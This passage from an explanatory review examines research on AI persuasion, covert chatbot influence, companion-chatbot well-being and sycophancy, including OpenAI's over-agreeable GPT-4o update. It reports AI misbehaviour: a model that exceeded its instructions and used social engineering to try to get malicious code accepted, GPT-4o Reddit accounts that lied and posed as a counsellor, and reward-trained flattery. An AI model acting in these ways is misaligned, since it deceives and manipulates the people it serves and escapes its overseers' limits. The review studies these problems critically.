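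Averages across many conversations can be much more predictable than individual reactions. In the debating and canvassing experiments, for example, a group's persuasiveness closely tracked how many checkable claims it made. But making many factual claims is not a manipulative cue, and an honest adviser may do it too. To show that they can rank models by their manipulative cues, researchers would have to measure both the cues and the average effects on real people for many models. Akbulut and colleagues compared only two sets of instructions for one model, and the large difference in cues predicted little about the effects on people.

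Existing automated rankings are not a substitute for that study. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes how the tests differ. In some, a model argues honestly about a social issue, while in others it tries to trick a simulated person into accepting a falsehood. The score may come from a judge model, from the simulated person's stated belief, or from a rule such as whether a payment went through. People often treat all of these scores as measures of a single ability to persuade, but a chatbot that does badly at tricking a simulated person could still be very good at persuading a real one with facts.

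Predictors may well improve. Shen and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old and gave them no examples to learn from. However, newer and more capable models were not consistently better at simulating Pohl and colleagues' participants. Developers would have to keep checking any predictor against real people, especially if they used its scores in training, because a chatbot trained to get a low score for influence might learn to influence people in ways the predictor misses.

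## Does influence last and build up over weeks and months?

Most experiments so far have measured people's beliefs within minutes of a single conversation. But many people talk to the same chatbot every day, and it isn't clear how months of use change its influence. The effect of each conversation might fade before the next one, or many small effects might add up to a change that no single conversation could produce.

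A chatbot can also start nudging its users without warning. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were hard to miss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could achieve with subtler nudging.

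### Eight weeks with a quietly biased assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to get used to it through tasks such as planning a trip. Those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly over this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

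The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks, and paid everyone for each week they had at least ten conversations. One group of 1,106 kept the normal chatbot. For another 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The last 632 people also used the normal chatbot, then had one conversation during the final survey in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

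In the quiet version, the instructions let the chatbot raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Someone who asked whether automation threatened their job might get a normal answer that mentioned UBI in passing as one possible remedy. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because everyday questions about work and money give a chatbot many chances to bring it up.

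| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| In points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In percentage points, if people had voted on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of quiet persuasion. The quiet version's effect is probably real but only just detectable. Velez and colleagues had preregistered a test for movement in one direction only, and the result would have been borderline in a test for movement in either direction. The estimated change of 1 percentage point in the imaginary vote could easily be due to chance.

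Participants also answered one question about UBI every week. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. This rules out a large build-up but is weaker evidence against a small one. Each weekly estimate had a margin of error of nearly ±0.04 SD, so the surveys could not have distinguished a slow climb to 0.034 SD from no change.

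### How many people heard the argument?

One reason for the small effect is that many people never heard the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of that group had still not encountered UBI by the end. It came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

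Most political topics would have offered even fewer opportunities for influence. Questions about economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations on the researchers' platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

A rough calculation can correct for the people whom the message never reached. If the chatbot had no effect on the 40% who never met the topic, the other 60% must account for the whole average, so the effect per person reached was

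0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD.

Velez and colleagues did a stricter version of this calculation, which counted people as reached only if the chatbot had argued its assigned side to them, since it sometimes mentioned UBI without doing so. Among people who took the final survey, being in the quiet-persuasion group raised the chance of having such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per person reached (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). By either estimate, the people who heard the argument moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, so the rarity of such conversations explains only part of the gap.

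The quiet chatbot's arguments were much thinner. In a typical conversation where it raised UBI, the sentences naming UBI came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. When arguing against UBI, the quiet chatbot also tended to concede its benefits before expressing doubts. It moved supporters by only 0.022 SD and opponents by 0.057 SD, whereas the open conversation moved supporters more.

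Hearing the argument more often did not seem to persuade people more. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the four weeks before the persuasion began to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to make its argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is the study's most direct evidence against build-up, though comparing one brief mention with two is a small test of what daily repetition might do.

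### Fresh effects and old ones

A difference in timing weakens the comparison between the two kinds of persuasion. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, when it was presumably strongest, but the quiet chatbot might have last mentioned UBI weeks before the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to mention UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the figure for the whole group. This subgroup may differ in other ways, because people choose when to talk about money, but the pattern suggests that part of the quiet chatbot's influence had worn off in everyone else.

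Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect remained, but they cancelled it because the quiet chatbot's effect was so small. Five to ten months after the debating and canvassing experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI shrank by the same proportion, it would end up at about 0.05 SD, hardly more than the effect of eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

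The same participants had already taken part in a side experiment that tracked a change in opinion for longer. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD while it was running. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and over the following weeks it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers had switched off the instructions, it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from chance.

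The effect on one belief lasted longer than the others. For eight weeks, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot remained less likely, by about 0.1 SD, to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. They may have forgotten the arguments but kept an impression of where the experts stood. The experiment was not preregistered, and with five questions and seven surveys, one lasting result could be partly luck.

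### How far do the results apply?

Velez and colleagues list reasons why a real company might influence people less than their chatbot did, or more. People care little about UBI, so their opinions of it should be easy to shift, and the payments and suggested topics gave the chatbot extra chances to persuade them. But a determined company could train a model to be persuasive rather than just instruct it, or feed it slanted sources. It would also have years to earn users' trust, while the participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

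The researchers also think that pushing harder would backfire, because people noticed even the restrained version. Compared with the normal chatbot group, the quiet-persuasion group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about an eighth of an SD. The quiet-persuasion group didn't send detectably fewer messages, but participants were being paid to keep talking. A company with a popular product might well accept effects this small.

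### Moral judgements that still differed after two weeks

A much smaller study seems to point the other way. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For four other acts, they talked to a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

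The ratings moved in the intended direction, and the shift remained when 47 of the participants returned about two weeks later. For acts where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks.

The evidence for growth is weak. The difference between the ratings after the conversation and those two weeks later could have been due to chance. Ratings of the acts that nobody had argued about also drifted down, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting that drift leaves the fall at 0.47 points both after the conversation and two weeks later. The 26 people whom the chatbot had urged to be stricter about some acts showed a somewhat larger shift at the follow-up, but that is weak evidence because the group was so small.

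The evidence for persistence is stronger, but the way the study chose a direction for each act complicates it. Suppose a student usually rates nepotism about 7 but happens to answer 8 on the first day. The chatbot argues for leniency because 8 is above the midpoint. Two weeks later the student gives the usual 7, which looks as if the chatbot persuaded them. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, would lower high ratings and raise low ones, as the chatbot was trying to do. The comparison acts don't fully control for it because they included both high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

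### Why a small study and a field trial can disagree

The two studies measured different things, so their findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Every participant in Hong Kong had a whole conversation about the act they were about to rate again. That is much closer to the open conversation about UBI, which also had a large effect, than to a passing remark in a chat about job applications. Such conversations can change minds in a laboratory even if a field trial finds that they rarely take place.

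The Hong Kong effects are also large partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They report effects of roughly 0.7 to 2 SD, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation about UBI. But they had sorted the acts by whether the first rating was high or low, which narrowed the spread of ratings within each group, and the same shift equals more SDs when the spread is smaller. The shift towards leniency was about half a point on a nine-point scale, which is proportionally smaller than the half-point shift on a five-point scale in the open conversation about UBI.

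Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. With 47 people, only a fairly large difference stands out from chance, so when a small study finds a clear effect, chance has often inflated it. Having each person rate both kinds of act removes the differences between people, which makes such a small study workable but doesn't remove this bias. The field trial had 2,566 people in its main comparison and could detect an effect a tenth the size of the open conversation's. Its result is the better guide to how a quiet instruction would affect ordinary users. It is less informative about people who regularly ask a chatbot for moral advice and get a full conversation each time.

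### Has AI persuasion shown up in elections?

Researchers disagree about what the gap between laboratory and field results means. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI could out-persuade experts, its effects should be visible by now. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

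This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Many other things can also make polls wrong, and an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation. Tadepalli has a better example, a campaign that used chatbots to text with voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the open one about UBI, which won over 21% of people, the campaign would have gained about four supporters for every thousand voters it texted.

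Covert foreign campaigns seem to have had the same difficulty. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A successful operation might be harder to catch, though.

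Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, has a similar explanation. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a settled view is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion is only modestly cheaper than traditional methods, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100.

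The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff helped run the largest laboratory experiments, says it remains unclear to what extent people would have long, detailed political conversations with an AI outside a study.

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, agrees with the sceptics about current AI but draws a different lesson for the future. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) places today's systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader in real-world settings. Linch gives more weight to their limited visible impact than to the experiments, but also thinks we know much less about AI's persuasive abilities than about its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Studies lag behind the newest models, and ethical rules limit what researchers can let a chatbot do.

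One unauthorised experiment suggests that those rules matter. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the model seems to have been more persuasive than 98% of the forum's users, whereas paid raters in OpenAI's own test had put its arguments at about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The experiment took place outside a laboratory, but on a forum whose members had already chosen to pay attention.

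The disagreement is partly about what counts as persuasion. Simon treats attention as an obstacle between a persuasive chatbot and its audience, while Linch counts winning attention as part of the skill, along with building relationships and starting movements. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) points out that the laboratory results mostly measure attitude change within a single text conversation, and argues that future systems could become better than the best human politicians and diplomats. If they do, a low reply rate to text messages sent in 2026 will be a poor guide to how persuasive they are.

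Harmful persuasion does not always need a large audience. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its instructions while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It used social engineering, meaning manipulation aimed at getting past security, to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI cautions that examples like this do not show how effective AI influence is.

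The sceptics have the better evidence about today's ordinary chatbots. Their argument is much weaker as a forecast, because Velez and colleagues tested only one cautious instruction on two existing models.

### A year of companion chatbots

Months of use might change more than political opinions. The worry about the lonely user in the first section was that talking to a chatbot might slowly replace talking to people, even though no one was trying to change the user's mind.

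The longest study of this kind followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personas, such as fictional characters and romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they did so for companionship and how much they confided in them. They also asked six questions about well-being, such as whether people felt lonely and were satisfied with life.

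People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and people who were heavier users at that later point had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link between use and well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots may displace human company. The estimated effects were small. Use that was 1 SD more intense was associated with about 0.02 SD lower well-being through less time spent with people.

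The main difficulty is telling which came first, because the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. A man who moves to a new city in the ninth month of the study might see fewer friends, feel worse, and start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. His answers would fit the pattern even if the chatbot had done him no harm or had helped a little. This is *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause.

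Zhang and colleagues adjusted for people's well-being at the start, which accounts for those who were already unhappy but not for changes during the study, such as the man's move in the ninth month. A better sign of harm would be heavy use at the start followed by lower well-being a year later. But once the researchers adjusted for current use, use at the start had no detectable link with later well-being.

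To test whether timing mattered, the researchers also filled in plausible values for each person's use during the year by blending their first and last answers. The link with well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as they gave the first answer more weight. Either reverse causation or a real harm that depended mostly on recent use would produce that pattern, and the data aren't sufficient to distinguish between them.

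### The people who did not come back

Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Heavier users and happier people were both less likely to return, so the loss could bias the results as well as make them less precise.

The survey's average life satisfaction scores are misleading as a measure of change among Character.AI users, because they cover different groups. At the start, average agreement with the statement "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 participants. A year later it was 4.41 among the 439 who came back, who had been less happy than the others to begin with.

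Drop-out can also create an apparent link between use and unhappiness where none exists. Suppose a study follows 100 heavy users and 100 light users of a chatbot, and a year later half of each group is unhappy, so use makes no difference. Among the light users, 25 happy and 25 unhappy people answer the follow-up survey. Among the heavy users, 40 unhappy people answer but only 10 happy ones, because the other happy users have lost interest in the chatbot and the surveys. Of those who answer, 80% of heavy users are unhappy, compared with 50% of light users.

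Zhang and colleagues used a standard remedy called a *Heckman correction*. They first estimated how likely each person was to return, based on their initial answers and how many tasks they had previously completed on Prolific. They then added a term to the main analysis that is largest for people who returned despite a low estimated chance of doing so. If these people differ from the rest in ways that nobody measured, the term should account for some of the difference.

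For the correction to work well, some variable has to affect whether people return without affecting their well-being. The best candidate is the number of completed tasks, which strongly predicted who came back. It may not qualify, because someone who spends many hours on paid online surveys might also be short of money or spend more time alone, and either could affect well-being. The correction also relies on assumptions about how the unmeasured differences are distributed, which the data can't confirm for people who left. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot eliminate bias from factors they did not observe.

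### Giving people a chatbot, or taking one away

Random assignment deals with reverse causation because people's loneliness doesn't affect which group they are put in. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no detectable overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

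People who saw the chatbot as more human did report that it had a greater impact on their relationships. The main measure of impact counted both help and harm, so a greater impact doesn't mean the chatbot hurt them. Guingrich and Graziano also didn't randomly assign anyone to see the chatbot as human. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see it that way, and they may have differed from the others in many ways.

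*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT compared different ways of using a chatbot. They gave some participants a personal topic to discuss each day, much as they might with a companion chatbot. They measured loneliness and time with other people separately, since someone can feel lonely in company, and also tracked problematic use. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much time to spend, so, as in the one-year study, the extra time may not have caused these outcomes. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

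Both trials gave people chatbots for a few weeks, which may reveal little about someone who has relied on one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI assistants away from people who already used them. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and used software to block more than thirty popular ones.

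Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 SD, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people in person. Their mood and broader well-being did not detectably change. The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among those who used ChatGPT more each day.

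Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 SD. That figure is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey but only 66% of the one-day group did. The two-week group also said they were still using AI less, so the benefit may have come from this continued reduction. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see friends. Zhao and colleagues had the comparison group give up AI for a day partly to reduce this problem. The trial also left out anyone unwilling to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

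Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations. A reviewer looking for signs of emotional dependence in those conversations would have found very little. Some participants said that during the two weeks they asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to an AI.

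## How can agreement with a user distort beliefs one message at a time?

In the eight-week trial, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change people's minds about a universal basic income. A chatbot can also change what someone believes without being given that aim, just by agreeing with them.

Suppose a man notices that two colleagues stop talking whenever he walks into the office kitchen. On Monday he asks a chatbot whether they might be trying to get him sacked. It replies that his worry makes sense and that sudden silences can be a sign of exclusion. On Wednesday he adds that nobody invited him to a planning meeting, and it lists common ways people get pushed out of a job. By Friday he assumes there is a plot and asks how to gather evidence of it, and the chatbot helps him set up a diary of incidents.

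A reviewer could defend each of these replies, because silences can mean exclusion and advisers often tell people with trouble at work to keep a diary. But nothing in the conversation prompted the man to consider other explanations, such as that his colleagues might be gossiping about someone else or planning his birthday.

*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits. An AI can be sycophantic without praising the user or saying anything false, for example by giving help that accepts whatever the user's last message assumed, or by giving way when the user pushes. In one simulated conversation that MIT Media Lab describes, a chatbot offered a balanced way to think about a job offer. When the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down.

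### From 10% to 75% in three replies

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose the man thinks there is a 10% chance of a plot, and that of 1,000 people with the same suspicion, 100 are right. Each of them asks a sensible friend, who agrees with 90% of the people who are right and 30% of those who are wrong. The friend therefore agrees with 90 people who are right and 270 who are wrong. Since 90 of these 360 people are right, hearing the friend agree should raise a person's belief from 10% to 25%.

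Only the ratio between the 90% and the 30% matters, which makes the sum easier to do with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

The man starts with odds of 1 to 9 (10%) that he is right. If he treats each agreement as three times as likely when he is right as when he is wrong, his odds rise to 3 to 9 (25%) after the first agreement, 9 to 9 (50%) after the second and 27 to 9 (75%) after the third.

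If the chatbot instead agrees with everyone, it agrees with all 100 people who are right and all 900 who are wrong. That means 10% of the people who hear agreement are right, the same as before. The ratio is 1, so the agreement carries no information. The man has become 75% sure there is a plot without learning anything about his colleagues.

Most real chatbots probably fall in between. The middle column below shows a chatbot that agrees with 90% of people who are right and 60% of people who are wrong.

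| Agreements heard | What the man believes | What he should believe if the chatbot agrees somewhat too easily | What he should believe if it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% | 10% |

Even the middle column overstates how much repeated agreement should count unless each agreement rests on something new. If the man described the same silence three times, the second and third agreements would add very little evidence, even if the chatbot was honest.

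His own messages make things worse, because someone who is 75% sure of a plot describes the week differently from someone who is 10% sure. He may leave out that one of the colleagues brought him a coffee. Even a chatbot that responded fairly to what he wrote would therefore find more to agree with on Friday than on Monday.

### Examples that always fit

A chatbot can also supply facts that support a user's belief instead of agreeing outright. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes the effect on a person who reasons correctly but doesn't know how the chatbot chose its facts. A sycophantic chatbot draws examples from p(d | h\*), the distribution of examples *d* expected if the user's current guess *h\** were true, whereas an impartial source draws them from the world as it is. The user then updates their beliefs as though the chatbot's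 examples had come from the world.

Someone who sticks with one guess grows steadily surer of it, but averaged over all the guesses people might have started with, their beliefs get no closer to the truth. If a tenth of people start by guessing that there is a plot, about a tenth will end up convinced of one, whether or not it exists.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. They stated a guess and their confidence, received another sequence from a GPT-5.1 chatbot, and guessed again, for three rounds. A typical guess was that the numbers go up by two. The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it can't help anyone choose between them, whereas 2, 8, 14 fits only the true rule and so shows that the guess is wrong.

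| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| The chatbot's own choice, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. More people in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating (16%, versus 2% in the confirming group), but that is unlikely to account for such large differences.

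The role of flattery is less clear. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to make people feel clever, and 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the tone. A safety team searching the transcripts for gushing praise would have missed the problem, and so would a fact-checker, because sequences such as 8, 10, 12 do follow the rule.

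### What if the user knows that the chatbot flatters?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how well a user could discount a chatbot's sycophancy if they knew about it and applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

In one version of their example, the user is trying to find out whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out 50% confident of it. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to how strongly she believes it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as that day's news stories, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing it if necessary.

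A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 (60% ÷ 40%) after each report of danger. Once she has heard twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call reaching this certainty within 100 rounds a *catastrophic delusional spiral*. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they happened in half of the simulated conversations with one that flattered her every time. Whether they did depended largely on which opinion she voiced first. A chatbot that flattered her in 10% of its replies still produced detectably more spirals than an impartial one.

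Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helped but didn't solve the problem. Each true story has a 40% chance of pointing towards danger, so an impartial chatbot gives the user a worrying story 40% of the time. If she keeps voicing doubts, a chatbot that always picks the more agreeable of two true stories gives her a worrying one whenever at least one of them points towards danger, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Because that is more than half, her doubts tend to grow even though every story is true.

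Chandra and colleagues then made the user fully understand how such chatbots work, except that she had to infer how often this one flattered her. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot if this one flattered her in 10% to 50% of its replies. Above 50%, she generally noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous for this user than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

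When a perfect reasoner with an accurate idea of how much chatbots vary becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most one time in a hundred. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases in error are sometimes small, but note that even a small rate affects many people when a product has a billion users.

Real people may do much worse than the informed user. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose cases *The New York Times* reported, developed outlandish beliefs over long chatbot conversations. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but carried on. But the simulated user's only source is the chatbot, whereas most people also have friends, newspapers and a doctor. The model shows that sycophancy could produce delusions in a careful person, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

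### Sycophantic compared with what?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, for example as someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that did one or the other.

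After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. People trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

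Rathje, Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The chatbots' one-sided facts changed people's opinions, while their validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. In the number puzzle, too, the examples seemed to matter more than the praise. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

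Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from criticism. They say they left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval. For the imagined disputes, criticism is a reasonable baseline, because most people thought the behaviour was wrong and a good friend might have said so. That baseline is harder to defend for the real conflicts, because the researchers heard only one side and some participants may have been in the right.

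In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. They made the neutral chatbot by having a second model strip any approving language from its replies. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters. The researchers deliberately chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

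People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, but they were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. They were also no more likely to think they were better than average, and no less humble about what they knew. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more. These studies could have missed small effects, but they suggest that much of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured came from the criticism.

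Ibrahim and colleagues found a different kind of harm. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, even though they spent just as much time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. A user who feels fully understood by a chatbot may start to find it hard work to be with friends.

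### A sycophantic chatbot that moderated people's choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without chatting first or after a few minutes with one of two chatbots, an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

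The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, and it was agreeable and flattering in all thirty tasks. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without it. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Where a task had a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. The more sycophantic version brought people's views together less, but it didn't detectably drive them apart.

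The table of agreements helps explain how this could happen. A chatbot that agrees with 90% of people who are right and 60% of people who are wrong is biased but still worth consulting. If it disagrees with the man about his colleagues, he should lower his belief from 10% to about 3%, because it disagrees with people who are wrong four times as often as with people who are right. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn to allow for the flattery and pick out the information. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less, which supports this view.

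This is the best evidence that ordinary sycophancy need not make people more extreme, but it may not apply to the man in the kitchen. A chatbot has plenty of information about dividing savings between funds, but all it has about his colleagues is what he types. Participants in the experiment had also only just formed their leanings, and mostly had little reason to be attached to them. However, the chatbot moderated people's choices about as much in subjective tasks as in objective ones, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on whether a task has a correct answer.

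### Approval in the moment

Developers can end up with a sycophantic chatbot without intending to. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Users' approval can be one of those signals. The man in the kitchen might click thumbs-up on Monday because the reply made him feel better. If he falls out with his whole department in March, the reply's score doesn't change. Training on such clicks favours replies that people like when they read them, as in the earlier example of Alice, whose assistant learned to soothe her about fast food.

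People often like agreement. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the endorsing replies as higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the model. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

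On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it far too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The chatbot's memory of past conversations may also have made the problem worse in some cases.

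Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of its behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it followed the users' feedback and released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

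The trial with real users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model will score well in both training and the test. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when such tests look good.

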